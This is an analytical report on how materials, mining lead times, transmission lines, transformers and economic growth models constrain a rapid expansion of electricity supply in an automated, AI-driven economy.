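Faster construction would also use steel, copper and aluminum faster. Installing 1,000 GW of solar panels in one year, about 1.5 times what the world installed in 2025, would take roughly 3% of the world's steel output but nearly 40% of its mined silver. Smelting and refining have sometimes grown by 20% to 25% a year for about a decade. Most mining has grown much more slowly, so in a very fast build-out, newly mined metal would probably run short long before the ore in the ground ran out.

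### What goes into a gigawatt

Inventories usually give material intensity in kilograms per megawatt, which is numerically equal to metric tons per gigawatt. Most of the figures below for solar, nuclear and gas come from *Quantifying mining requirement and waste for energy sustainability* (Ermakova, Sen and colleagues, 2025). Most of those for wind come from *Renewable Energy Materials Properties Database* (Cooperman, Eberle and colleagues, 2023), an inventory for the US Department of Energy. The copper figures also draw on an IEA comparison that excludes steel, aluminum and concrete, reprinted by the law firm White & Case (2023). The silicon and silver figures for solar are approximate current values.

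| Tons per GW | Solar | Onshore wind | Nuclear | Gas, combined cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and iron | 56,000 | 116,000–194,000 | 65,000 | 31,000 |
| Concrete | 47,000 | 394,000–414,000 | 166,000 | 98,000 |
| Aluminum | 19,000 | 2,900–4,200 | 18 | 200 |
| Copper | 2,800–7,000 | 2,900–5,600 | 730–1,500 | 1,100 |
| Silicon | 2,000 | Trace | Trace | Trace |
| Silver | 10 | Trace | 3 | Trace |

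The next table divides these amounts by the electricity that 1 GW delivers in a year. It uses the world average capacity factors for solar, wind and nuclear, and 80% for gas.

| Tons per TWh of yearly output | Solar | Onshore wind | Nuclear | Gas, combined cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and iron | 58,000 | 60,000–101,000 | 9,400 | 4,400 |
| Concrete | 49,000 | 204,000–215,000 | 24,000 | 14,000 |
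| Aluminum | 20,000 | 1,500–2,200 | 3 | 30 |
| Copper | 2,900–7,300 | 1,500–2,900 | 100–220 | 160 |
| Silicon | 2,100 | Trace | Trace | Trace |
| Silver | 10 | Trace | 0.5 | Trace |

Gas plants need the least bulk material, but the castings and forgings for their turbines are in short supply. Nuclear's advantage over solar is probably smaller than it looks here, because the reactor figures come from the Atomic Energy Commission, which closed in 1975, and newer reactors seem to be heavier. Latitude Media's *Clean tech mining is getting less extractive as efficiency improves* gives 300,000 to 600,000 tons of material per gigawatt for nuclear and wind, and just over 100,000 for solar. Ermakova and colleagues' figures add up to about 235,000 for nuclear and 212,000 for solar. On the newer figures, solar needs 1.2 to 2.4 times as much material as nuclear for the same yearly output, compared with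 more than six times as much on the older ones.

Some published figures for materials per gigawatt are clearly wrong. Ermakova and colleagues list 380 tons of indium per gigawatt of solar. At that rate, the panels installed in 2025 would have contained about 250,000 tons, more than 200 times what the world refines in a year. The figure is presumably for a kind of thin-film panel, because ordinary silicon panels need hardly any indium. Ermakova and colleagues also list 2.2 million tons of concrete per gigawatt of wind, over five times the Department of Energy figure. ASME's *Material Limits Impact Infrastructure Plans* gives about 500,000 tons per gigawatt for whole turbines and their foundations, 70% of it concrete, which is much closer to what Cooperman and colleagues found.

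Many comparisons divide the material a plant needs by the electricity it generates over its lifetime. By that measure, the Breakthrough Institute's *Updated Mining Footprints and Raw Material Needs for Clean Energy* gives 0.6 to 1.4 tons per gigawatt-hour for nuclear, 1.8 for solar and 7.1 for onshore wind. This is a sensible way to compare environmental damage, but it understates how much material long-lived plants need during a rapid build-out, because a reactor that will run for sixty years still needs all its steel before it opens.

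Miners also have to dig up far more rock than they sell as metal. For nickel, the ratio is about 250 to 1. Even so, coal power requires 26 times as much mining as solar for the same electricity once the fuel is included, according to Our World in Data's *Low-carbon technologies need far less mining than fossil fuels* (2024). The world therefore already has plenty of excavators and trucks, but it may not have enough operating mines with the right ore.

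### Adding 1,000 GW or 10,000 GW of solar in a year

Each share below is the requirement divided by approximate world production in 2025: 1,850 million tons of steel, 74 million tons of new aluminum, 23 million tons of mined copper and 26,000 tons of mined silver.

| | 1,000 GW | Share of output | 10,000 GW | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 56 million tons | 3% | 560 million tons | 30% |
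| Aluminum | 19 million tons | 26% | 190 million tons | 260% |
| Copper | 2.8–7.0 million tons | 12–30% | 28–70 million tons | 120–300% |
| Silver | 10,000 tons | 38% | 100,000 tons | 380% |

The world's factories could already make 1,000 GW of solar panels a year. The 647 GW installed in 2025 used about two thirds of the materials that 1,000 GW would need. Supplying the remaining third would take about another 14% of mined silver and another 4% to 11% of mined copper, which would be difficult but possible.

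Installing 10,000 GW would add about 30% to the world's electricity supply, but doing so in a single year is impossible with present designs. Doubling the supply in one year would take 33,000 GW, and the frames and supports alone would use all the steel the world makes in a year.

Solar developers could outbid many other buyers of copper. At $10,000 a ton, the copper in a gigawatt of solar costs at most $70 million. If the price tripled, a solar farm that costs $1 billion per gigawatt would become at most 14% more expensive. Builders and carmakers would use less copper at that price, which could free some for a fast solar build-out before new mines opened.

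A single country depends much more on trade. The 600 GW of panels needed for the first year of Binder's first doubling would contain 11 million tons of aluminum, about seventeen times what American smelters make in a year.

Wind power depends on different scarce materials. Cooperman and colleagues estimate that building 90 GW of turbines a year in the United States would use 10% to 35% of the world's annual production of neodymium, a metal for strong magnets, and 28% to 104% of its production of carbon fiber, based on output around 2020. Those turbines would add about 6% a year to the American electricity supply, assuming the capacity factor of American wind farms, which is roughly a third. Manufacturers can avoid neodymium magnets by using a gearbox and a different generator.

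### The fastest growth in metal supply

The figures in this table are rounded from public production statistics.

| | Period | Start, million tons | End, million tons | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bauxite mining | 1939–1943 | 0.38 | 6.3 | 102% | 1.0 year |
| US aluminum | 1939–1943 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| Lithium mining, world | 2015–2024 | 0.032 | 0.24 | 25% | 3.1 years |
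| Polysilicon, world | 2005–2024 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Chinese aluminum | 2000–2007 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Chinese steel | 2000–2007 | 128 | 490 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Steel, world | 2000–2007 | 850 | 1,350 | 6.8% | 10.5 years |
| Copper mining, world | 2000–2024 | 13.2 | 23 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Silver mining, world | 2000–2024 | 0.0181 | 0.0255 | 1.4% | 48 years |

Four of these expansions were slightly faster than the 19% a year in Binder's first doubling, but only the American wartime programs exceeded the 41% a year in the second. The industries producing lithium and polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, were very small when they began expanding. China's steel industry was already large, but steelmakers could import iron ore, mostly from Australia and Brazil. Ore prices rose more than fivefold as miners struggled to keep up with demand.

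Prices also suggest that demand limited some of these records. Polysilicon was so scarce in 2008 that spot prices passed $400 a kilogram. The price fell to around $60 after new plants opened, which took two or three years. Lithium prices collapsed in 2023 after a similar rush to expand, and several mines closed. Producers in both industries could probably have kept expanding if buyers had wanted more.

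Copper is harder to interpret, because its demand grew slowly too. At the recent pace, miners raise annual output by about half a million tons each year, enough for another 75 to 190 GW of solar. Silver output depends even less on its own price, because most silver comes from mines that mainly produce lead, zinc, copper or gold.

### Smelters take years, mines take decades

A company with money and permits can usually build a smelter or refinery in one to three years. According to the IEA, mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took more than sixteen years on average to go from discovery to production. Exploration and feasibility studies took about twelve of those years, and planning and construction took about four. Copper mines averaged about seventeen years, while Australian lithium mines, whose ore lies in hard rock near the surface, averaged about four.

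The geological work consists of drilling holes, measuring the metal in the samples and mapping the deposit. A well-funded team can often finish this in a few years. Many deposits then sit untouched because prices are low or the owner has better projects, so the average includes a lot of waiting that the geological work doesn't require.

Engineering takes longest in deep mines. Oyu Tolgoi in Mongolia already had an open pit when its main underground expansion began in 2016, but sustained underground production started only in 2023. Miners had to dig long tunnels beneath the ore, and a dispute with the government also delayed them. Robots that could work in heat and bad air might shorten the engineering stage considerably.

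Getting permission can take longer than either. Geologists found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, and its owners submitted a mining plan in 2013. The mine was still years from production in 2026, after a long fight over land sacred to the Apache. A government could end such a dispute by decree, though this would seriously harm the people who live there. Even then, the ore would take years to reach because it lies about two kilometers down.

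American bauxite mining faced no serious version of these obstacles during the Second World War, and output rose more than sixteenfold in four years. Geologists already knew the Arkansas deposits, much of the ore was shallow, and the government wanted it urgently. A crash program today would also start with known deposits and extensions of existing mines, which avoid most of the sixteen-year wait.

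Investors would still worry about a later slump in panel production. Le Bihan and colleagues expect one if a build-out installs more than about 70% of its final capacity within one average panel lifetime. A copper mine that took ten years to open could start producing just as the slump began.

### Using less of the scarce metals

Aluminum conducts about 61% as well as copper, so an aluminum cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area, but it weighs half as much because aluminum is less dense. Replacing 7 million tons of copper, the higher estimate for 1,000 GW of solar, would take about 3.5 million tons of aluminum, or 5% of world output. Motors and transformers are harder to convert because thicker windings make them bigger.

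Solar manufacturers have already cut silver from more than 50 tons per gigawatt around 2010 to about 10. They print it in fine lines that collect current from each cell. Copper conducts nearly as well and costs far less, but it corrodes and can damage the silicon unless a barrier separates the two. Some companies now coat copper particles with silver, and others plate the lines in copper and use no silver. If the average fell to 2 tons per gigawatt, 10,000 GW of panels would take 77% of mined silver instead of 380%.

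Silicon use in solar cells has fallen from about 16 grams per watt in the early 2000s to about 2. Wafers, the slices of silicon that become cells, have gone from around 180 micrometers thick in the mid-2010s to 130, which alone saves 28% of the silicon in each one. Thinner saw wires also waste less silicon, and more efficient cells produce more power from the same area.

These savings make older inventories a poor guide to the materials a future build-out would need. New designs also take time to adopt, because manufacturers have to test whether a new contact or cable will survive for decades outdoors.

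### Reserves and yearly output

*Reserves* are the part of known deposits that companies can mine profitably with current technology. They grow when prices rise, methods improve or geologists drill more holes. World copper reserves were about 280 million tons in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, and reserves are now 980 million tons.

*Future Demand for Electricity Generation Materials Under Different Climate Mitigation Scenarios*, a study in *Joule*, covers 15 materials in 75 scenarios to 2050. In the study, reserves of every material look ample for ordinary climate plans, but production of some would have to grow a great deal.

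Binder estimates the materials needed for much larger solar systems. His lightweight design is a plastic film that crews roll out on the ground. It uses perovskites, a family of light-absorbing crystals, instead of silicon. He chose the materials mainly to save energy in manufacturing, and his estimates include cables and batteries. A system of 18 terawatts (TW) would supply about five times the world's present electricity, and one of 1 petawatt (PW), or 1,000 TW, would supply about 275 times the present amount. The last column compares the smallest system's material needs with approximate current production.

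| Million tons | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | Known reserves | Years of current output for 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 | 0.3 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 980 | 0.7 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 140 | 1.3 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 95 | 0.3 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 6.3 | About 50 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Cesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | At most 0.19 | No reliable figure |

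Demand for iodine and cesium would exceed known reserves at 100 TW, and demand for nickel and tin would exceed them at 1 PW. Binder notes that seawater could supply more iodine and that other designs could probably do without cesium. For the same average output, his system would use roughly thirty to seventy times less copper than today's solar farms at the world average capacity factor. Nobody has built such a system, and keeping perovskites working outdoors for even a year is still difficult.

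A material's reserves and its annual production are separate limits. Known iodine reserves are four times what the 18 TW system needs, but extracting the needed amount would take about fifty years at the current rate of production. A country that wanted to build quickly would have to expand iodine production enormously.

Binder designs every component, including the panels, to last only one year, which makes the annual flow of materials even more important. Once the system stopped growing, owners would have to replace all of it every year. At 1 PW, that would take 884 million tons of newly mined copper a year, 38 times what mines now produce, unless the owners recycled nearly all of the old metal.

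## Transmission lines and transformers as a separate limit

A finished power station adds nothing to supply until a line can carry its output to users. In the United States, getting permission for a new line often takes longer than building the power station. China builds long lines in about two years, but it still wastes a lot of wind and solar power.

A transformer beside each power station raises the voltage for the journey, and others lower it again near the customer. High voltage matters because a wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current:

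heat loss = (power ÷ voltage)² × resistance

A wire loses a hundredth as much energy when it delivers the same power at ten times the voltage. American transmission lines mostly run at 69 to 765 kilovolts (kV). They meet at substations, which contain transformers, as well as switches that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second.

Too much current overheats a wire and makes it sag toward trees. On long lines, voltage and stability problems usually limit the flow of power before overheating does. Operators also keep some capacity free in case another line fails. When a line is full, which is called *congestion*, they turn down a cheap plant on one side and run a more expensive one on the other.

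### Lines built in the United States and China

The table shows how many miles of new US transmission lines of at least 345 kV opened each year, as counted by the consultancy Grid Strategies. The figure for 2015 to 2019 is approximate.

| Period | Miles per year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 1,700 |
| 2013 alone | Nearly 4,000 |
| 2015–2019 | About 900 |
| 2020–2023 | 350 |
| 2023 alone | 55 |
| 2024 | 888 |

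*Fewer New Miles* (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) originally reported 322 miles of new transmission lines for 2024. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), which supported the study, raised the figure to 888 after federal regulators revised their data. Counts for recent years can therefore be far too low. Utilities had about 7,100 miles planned or under construction through 2032, or roughly 900 a year.

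American utilities do much more work on the grid than these figures suggest. The U.S. Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) counts 85,000 miles of lines that were new, upgraded or rebuilt between 2016 and 2024, equal to 16% of the network. But two thirds of them were rated at 69 or 138 kV, and many replaced old lines on the same route.

China has built a network of ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines, which run at 800 kV or more for direct current and 1,000 kV for alternating current. The first opened in 2009. By the end of 2025, China had 46 UHV projects with more than 62,000 km of line, according to Global Transmission Report's *China completes 46 UHV projects with 62,000-plus km lines by 2025*. The Hunan provincial government reports that the direct-current part grew from 28,000 km to more than 40,000 km in five years. The United States has only 3,810 km of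 high-voltage direct-current lines in total, according to Golden's *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics*.

The next table covers State Grid, the company that runs most of China's network. The figures come from Business Sweden's *State Grid UHV construction project*, GMT8 Press (2025), GMT8 Press' *State Grid has completed a total of 42 ultra-high voltage projects* (2026) and Sxcoal.

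| Date | UHV projects completed | Capacity between provinces and regions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 38 | – |
| August 2025 | 41 | Over 350 GW |
| End of 2025 | 42 | 370 GW |
| Mid-2026 | 43 | Over 380 GW |

State Grid plans 15 more ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines by 2030, which would raise capacity between provinces by 35%, according to Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra-high voltage transmission lines by 2030*. This increase is about 26 GW a year. The capacity figures probably include ordinary lines, since a typical UHV direct-current line carries about 8 GW.

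Length alone understates how much UHV lines add. State Grid started eight direct-current projects over nearly five years, totaling 13,600 km and more than 50 GW. If the lines have similar capacities, multiplying each line's capacity by its length gives a total of about 53,000 gigawatt-miles. Shreve and colleagues estimate the whole American network at about 150,000 gigawatt-miles.

### The Texas CREZ program

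Texas is the best American example of fast line construction. In the early 2000s it had a lot of wind in the west and most of its customers in the east. Developers couldn't finance wind farms without transmission lines, which utilities couldn't justify building until the wind farms existed. In 2005 the legislature told regulators to choose Competitive Renewable Energy Zones (CREZ) and plan lines to them before the wind farms were built.

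According to Littlechild and Baldick (2026), in *The Significance of the Texas CREZ Process for Transmission Planning Today*, Texas regulators chose five zones in 2007, approved a plan in 2008 and selected the builders in 2009. They settled the routes between 2009 and 2011, according to the Baker Institute's *Texas CREZ Lines*. The last lines were complete on January 30, 2014.

The plan originally called for 2,963 miles of lines for $4.97 billion. The real routes were longer because the designers had drawn straight lines between approximate locations, according to North American Windpower's *Texas' $7 Billion Transmission Initiative Nears Finish Line*. Texas ended up with nearly 3,600 miles for about $6.9 billion and spread the cost over all customers on its main grid.

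The CREZ lines could serve 18.5 GW of wind, about 50% more than Texas had in October 2013, according to The Texas Tribune's *$7 Billion CREZ Project Nears Finish* (2013). The state had about 20 GW of wind by the end of 2016. At a capacity factor of one third, 18.5 GW generates about 54 TWh a year, or 16% of what the Texas grid supplied when the lines opened. But the lines opened nine years after the law that led to them.

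The program also had costs that its budget left out. A later study cited by Littlechild and Baldick estimates that nearby households lost up to $241 million through noise, spoiled views and worries about safety, mostly without compensation.

The table below compares build rates with system size. The third row is an estimate based on the Department of Energy's breakdown by voltage.

| | Lines counted | Km per year | Km per TWh of yearly supply |
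|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | New, 345 kV and above | 6,400 | 1.6 |
| United States, 2024 | New, 345 kV and above | 1,400 | 0.3 |
| United States, 2016–2024 | New or rebuilt, about 230 kV and above | 5,100 | 1.4 |
| Texas, 2009–2014 | CREZ, 345 kV | 1,300 | About 4 |
| China, 2025 | New, 220 kV and above | 47,500 | 4.5 |
| China, 2021–2025 | UHV direct current | 2,400 | 0.3 |

The 2025 figure for China comes from GMT8 Press's *In 2025, China's investment in power grid construction projects increased by 5.1%* (2026). Relative to the size of its system, Texas built lines almost as fast as China does now, even though the Texas figure counts only lines in the program. American crews and suppliers can therefore work much faster than the recent national record suggests.

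### Building time and waiting time

Ten West Link, a 125-mile line between Arizona and California, took far longer to approve and prepare than to build. California's grid operator approved it in July 2014. Construction began 102 months later, in January 2023, and the line opened 15 months after that, in April 2024.

The whole project took 117 months. It would have taken 103.5 months if robots had built the line ten times faster, and 21 months if approvals had taken six months and people had built the line at the same speed.

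Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile transmission line between Iowa and Wisconsin, won regional approval in 2011 but did not open until September 2024, largely because of lawsuits over its path through a wildlife refuge. The Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low-cost, reliable, and abundant energy* (2026) cites an industry group's estimate that an American line takes an average of six and a half years to get a permit.

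*UHV line addresses imbalance in energy map* (Zheng, 2025) reports that China's Hami–Chongqing line is 2,260 km long and cost 28.6 billion yuan ($4 billion). Construction started in August 2023 and finished in June 2025, a pace of about 100 km a month, compared with 13 km a month for Ten West Link. The line is eleven times as long as Ten West Link but took only seven months longer to build, because many crews can work on different parts of a long line at once.

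Automated labor would therefore matter most once a government had made approvals quick, when a shortage of crews might be the next limit. AI could also draft applications and plan routes, but it could help opponents write objections too. Settling disputes over routes can save time without new technology. In Texas, the parties formally settled 32 of the 44 route cases in the CREZ program.

Gas pipelines provide further evidence that the law is a large part of the problem. A federal agency can approve the route of a pipeline that crosses state borders, but it has no comparable power over electric lines. American companies built an average of 534 miles of large gas pipelines a year from 2020 to 2024, more than the average for high-voltage lines even after the correction for 2024.

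### Transformers

Buyers of large transformers were waiting two to three years in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's Zhou in *AI, power and the new geopolitics of energy*. The wait had shortened slightly but was still longer than many solar farms take to build.

A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tons. Its core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of this steel. Workers wind insulated copper around the core's legs largely by hand, a skill that takes years to master. They then dry the paper insulation in a vacuum oven, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer well above its normal voltage. Most of these transformers are custom designs, which makes the work hard to automate.

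Manufacturers are expanding, but new factories take years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia in 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. The Trump administration has banned foreign grid components, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission*. The ban could worsen the shortage if it covers large transformers, because the United States has imported most of them.

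The 600 GW of panels in the first year of Binder's first doubling come to roughly 480 GW of alternating-current capacity. If one transformer served every 300 MW, connecting them would take 1,600 large transformers. The country bought about 750 in 2019. It would also need many more at the other end of the lines to lower the voltage again.

No physical limit prevents manufacturers from making many more transformers. Standard designs, robots that could wind copper, and more factories making electrical steel would probably help a great deal. Transformer manufacturers have the same reason to be cautious about expanding as gas turbine makers.

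### Power that the grid already wastes

One estimate is that Chinese grid operators turned away 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, which would be more than a fifth of what those plants could have generated. Official rates for 2025 were much lower, at around 5% or 6%, so the estimate may be too high. More transmission lines would not save all of this power, because neighboring provinces often have a surplus at the same time.

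In the United States, transmission congestion cost about $21 billion in 2022, $11 billion in 2023 and $12 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The 2024 figure is about $3 per megawatt-hour averaged over all electricity, but most of the cost falls in 5% of the hours. S&P Global (2025) reports that several American grid operators are curtailing more wind and solar power, partly because they lack lines to the places that need it.

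Some missing lines would be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, wholesale prices in Texas and neighboring regions differed by an average of $31 to $48 per megawatt-hour. A 1 GW link that always sent power toward the higher price would have been worth:

8.76 million MWh × $31 to $48 = $270 million to $420 million a year

Prices during the 2021 winter storm inflate this average. Even so, Texas has kept its grid mostly separate, partly to avoid federal regulation. Elsewhere, federal rules have required regions to coordinate their planning since 2011, but Shreve and colleagues report that this process has not produced any lines between regions.

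Data centers are also waiting for power. In late 2025, two finished buildings in Santa Clara, California, each designed for 48 MW, stood empty because the local utility couldn't supply them yet. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that data centers totaling 143.5 GW were seeking connections to the main Texas grid in October 2025, when the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW; many of those projects will never be built.

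The typical American power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. Developers who signed connection agreements in 2023 had typically waited 34 months for them. Much of that time goes to running computer studies of how a new plant would affect the grid, and rerunning them when other developers drop out. AI could plausibly speed up these studies long before robots could build transmission lines.

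### Ways around the limit

Replacing the wires on an existing line, called *reconductoring*, doesn't require a new route. Modern wires with a composite core can carry about twice as much current because they sag less when hot. Some 4,000 miles of American line will need replacing each year for the next few decades, according to KBIA's *Study* (2026). If utilities doubled the capacity of every line they replaced, they would expand the network by about 0.8% a year. Reconductoring is a good way to relieve particular bottlenecks, but that rate is far too slow for the fastest AI scenarios. It also does little for long lines that reach their voltage or stability limit before the wires get too hot.

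Batteries let a transmission line carry power for more hours of the day. The 1 GW desert data center described earlier needs 4.3 GW of panels. If the data center were in a distant city, a line without batteries would need about 4.3 GW of capacity to carry all the midday output. With 16 GWh of batteries beside the panels, a 1 GW line would be enough on an average day.

Texas also lets power plants connect before the surrounding grid can carry their full output, if they agree to reduce it when lines are full. Plants can start running sooner this way, but they may have to waste more power.

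Putting a data center beside its power station avoids most of the new lines. The CREZ program gives a rough idea of the savings:

3,600 miles ÷ 18.5 GW ≈ 195 miles per GW

$6.9 billion ÷ 18.5 GW ≈ $370 million per GW

EPRI forecasts 9 GW of new AI demand a year. At this ratio, meeting it would take about 1,750 miles of new line each year, slightly more than the United States built in an average year in the early 2010s. Binder's first doubling adds an average of 98 GW in its first year, which would take 19,000 miles, nearly five times the 2013 total.

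Most projects need less line than this. The United States added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), but did not build 10,000 miles of new high-voltage line to connect it. Developers prefer sites near lines with spare capacity, but those sites will become scarcer as the system grows.

Colocation may not save money. A site without a grid connection needs a 40% surplus of gas turbines or engines, which costs $700 million to $800 million per gigawatt, about twice the $370 million for the lines it replaces. The owner gains mainly by starting years earlier, since the lines would cost less than two weeks of an AI cloud's revenue.

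An automated economy could extend this approach to new smelters and factories by building them in deserts beside solar farms and using railways and ships to move ore and finished goods. Existing cities and factories would still depend on the grid, so a country could expand its electricity supply quickly at new industrial sites while power remained scarce where most people live.

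## Models of how fast an automated economy could expand its power supply

Most of the delays described so far involve people, such as regulators, objecting landowners, cautious turbine makers and the few workers who can wind a large transformer. Some theorists have modeled how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. In the most detailed of these models, by Damon Binder, electricity supply doubles about four years after full automation and doubles again two years later.

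### Why theorists set past records aside

In the past, a company that doubled its machines usually needed many more workers to run them, and the supply of workers could not be increased by manufacturing. Extra machines produce little without operators, so investors soon stop buying them. Binder notes that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. On this view, the records of the 1950s and 1960s only show how fast economies can grow when the supply of workers limits them.

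The argument explains slow long-run growth better than it explains the build-outs in those records. France stopped ordering reactors because it had too much electricity, and Ten West Link spent most of its ten years waiting for approval. Neither was short of workers. A fixed workforce may have contributed to France's surplus by limiting how much power the country could use, but it doesn't explain Ten West Link's permit delays.

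### Two rough estimates of a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought reaches its doubling time of about a year by two routes. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If all that value consisted of new factories and machines, manufacturing capital would double in about two years. Human labor currently accounts for roughly half of production costs, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robots. They also expect AI managers to make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

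The other route asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done per hour would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000:

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

This estimate is too optimistic because the robot's price includes only a small share of the factory's construction cost, which is normally spread over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to recover that cost in about one year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

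The two estimates agree, but this is weak evidence because both depend on guessed adjustments of a factor of two or more. Both also describe manufacturing, which needs much less capital per dollar of output than electricity does. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950, and the projection was accurate to within a few percentage points, according to Binder. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

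The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady growth that such an economy can reach if it reinvests everything it produces. A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. A factory with 100 machines makes 100 new machines a year and uses 25 units of electricity. Supplying one unit of electricity a year takes a power station containing 4 machines, so the factory's supply takes another 100. Together, 200 machines produce 100 machines a year:

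growth rate = 100 ÷ (100 + 25 × 4) = 0.5 per year

The growth rate of 50% a year is continuous, which is equal to 65% over a full year and gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 years. To sustain it, the owners have to put half the new machines into factories and half into power stations. Putting more into factories would leave some machines idle for lack of electricity, and putting more into power stations would produce more electricity than the factories could use.

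If power stations needed 12 machines per unit instead of 4, the growth rate would fall to 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25 per year, and doubling would take 2.8 years. The factory would be as productive as before but would need a much larger power system. Wear also slows growth. If 5% of all machines wore out each year, the original rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.45.

The first post in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of 2026, does the same calculation for 398 American industries. It looks for the highest growth rate at which every industry satisfies:

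output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital required

The table shows the results as continuous yearly rates. Every row uses 2017 American production methods, apart from automation, and each row adds an assumption to those in the row above. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock except during maintenance.

| Assumptions added | Current hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
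|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital arrives after a delay | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume about half of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If all output is reinvested, the economy doubles in 14 months at emergency hours, including delays. If some is consumed, doubling takes 2.2 years, or about three years at current hours. The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference. If robot bodies cost $300,000 instead of $30,000 and replacing labor took ten times as much computing, the second row's emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, for a doubling time of 18 months.

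These rates apply to an economy that has already been reorganized around growth. Machinery makes up 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, compared with 1.1% in the American economy today, and primary metals make up 6.7%, compared with 0.6%.

### From today's economy to the first two doublings

Getting to that economy takes several years. A simple version of the problem starts with investors who spend a fixed share of GDP on a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If *λ* is the sector's growth rate, *s* is the share of GDP and *c* is the capital needed for a dollar of yearly output, the sector becomes as large as the original economy after:

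time = (1 ÷ *λ*) × ln(1 + *λc* ÷ *s*)

Because *s* is inside a logarithm, large differences in investment produce proportionally much smaller differences in doubling time. In the second post of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy doubles in about five years if investors spend 13% of GDP and in about twelve years if they spend 0.1%.

The full transition model divides the American economy into 71 industries. A planner chooses how much to invest in each but can't cut anyone's present consumption. In the model, production of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them now, while utilities grow slowest.

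The next table gives Binder's doubling times for utilities at emergency hours, with robots and computers at their estimated cost. The delay is the average time between spending money on new capital and using it. The yearly rates are his doubling times converted to compound growth.

| Most that the economy reinvests | Delay | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | None | 2.4 years (33% a year) | 1.4 years (64%) |
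| Everything above today's consumption | Half a year | 4.1 years (18%) | 1.9 years (44%) |
| 50% of output | Half a year | 4.3 years (17%) | 2.3 years (35%) |
| 30% of output | Half a year | 5.3 years (14%) | 3.2 years (24%) |
| 30% of output | One year | 6.7 years (11%) | Over 3.3 years (under 24%) |

Binder rounds these times to four years for the first doubling and two for the second, which means growth of 19% and then 41% a year. Among systems that started with about 100 TWh or more, the fastest grew by about 12% a year over a decade: the Soviet Union in the 1950s, Japan in the 1960s, and China from 2000 to 2010, when its generation rose from about 1,360 to 4,210 TWh. Binder's first doubling is about one and a half times as fast as the growth of these systems, and the second is more than three times as fast. In the slowest case in the table, the first doubling is slightly slower than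 China's growth, but the American system is now more than three times as large as China's was in 2000.

The first doubling takes 4.3 years if there are no delays and factories keep their current hours. This is close to the four-year estimate that includes both delays and round-the-clock operation, because their effects roughly cancel out. With delays but without round-the-clock operation, the first doubling would take longer than four years.

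### Why electricity limits the growth rate

The US electricity industry has about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A power company that spent all its revenue on new plants would therefore take over seven years to double in size, even if its fuel were free.

Solar power makes this worse because it replaces fuel with equipment. Later in the series, Binder calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its capital must run to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace that capital, counting everything the suppliers use. Electricity's payback time is 30 days with today's mix of fuels, but 1.6 years if solar panels generate all the power and electricity replaces fossil fuels throughout the economy. Part of the increase comes from the panels themselves, and the rest comes from steelworks and other suppliers using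 electricity where they now burn coal or gas.

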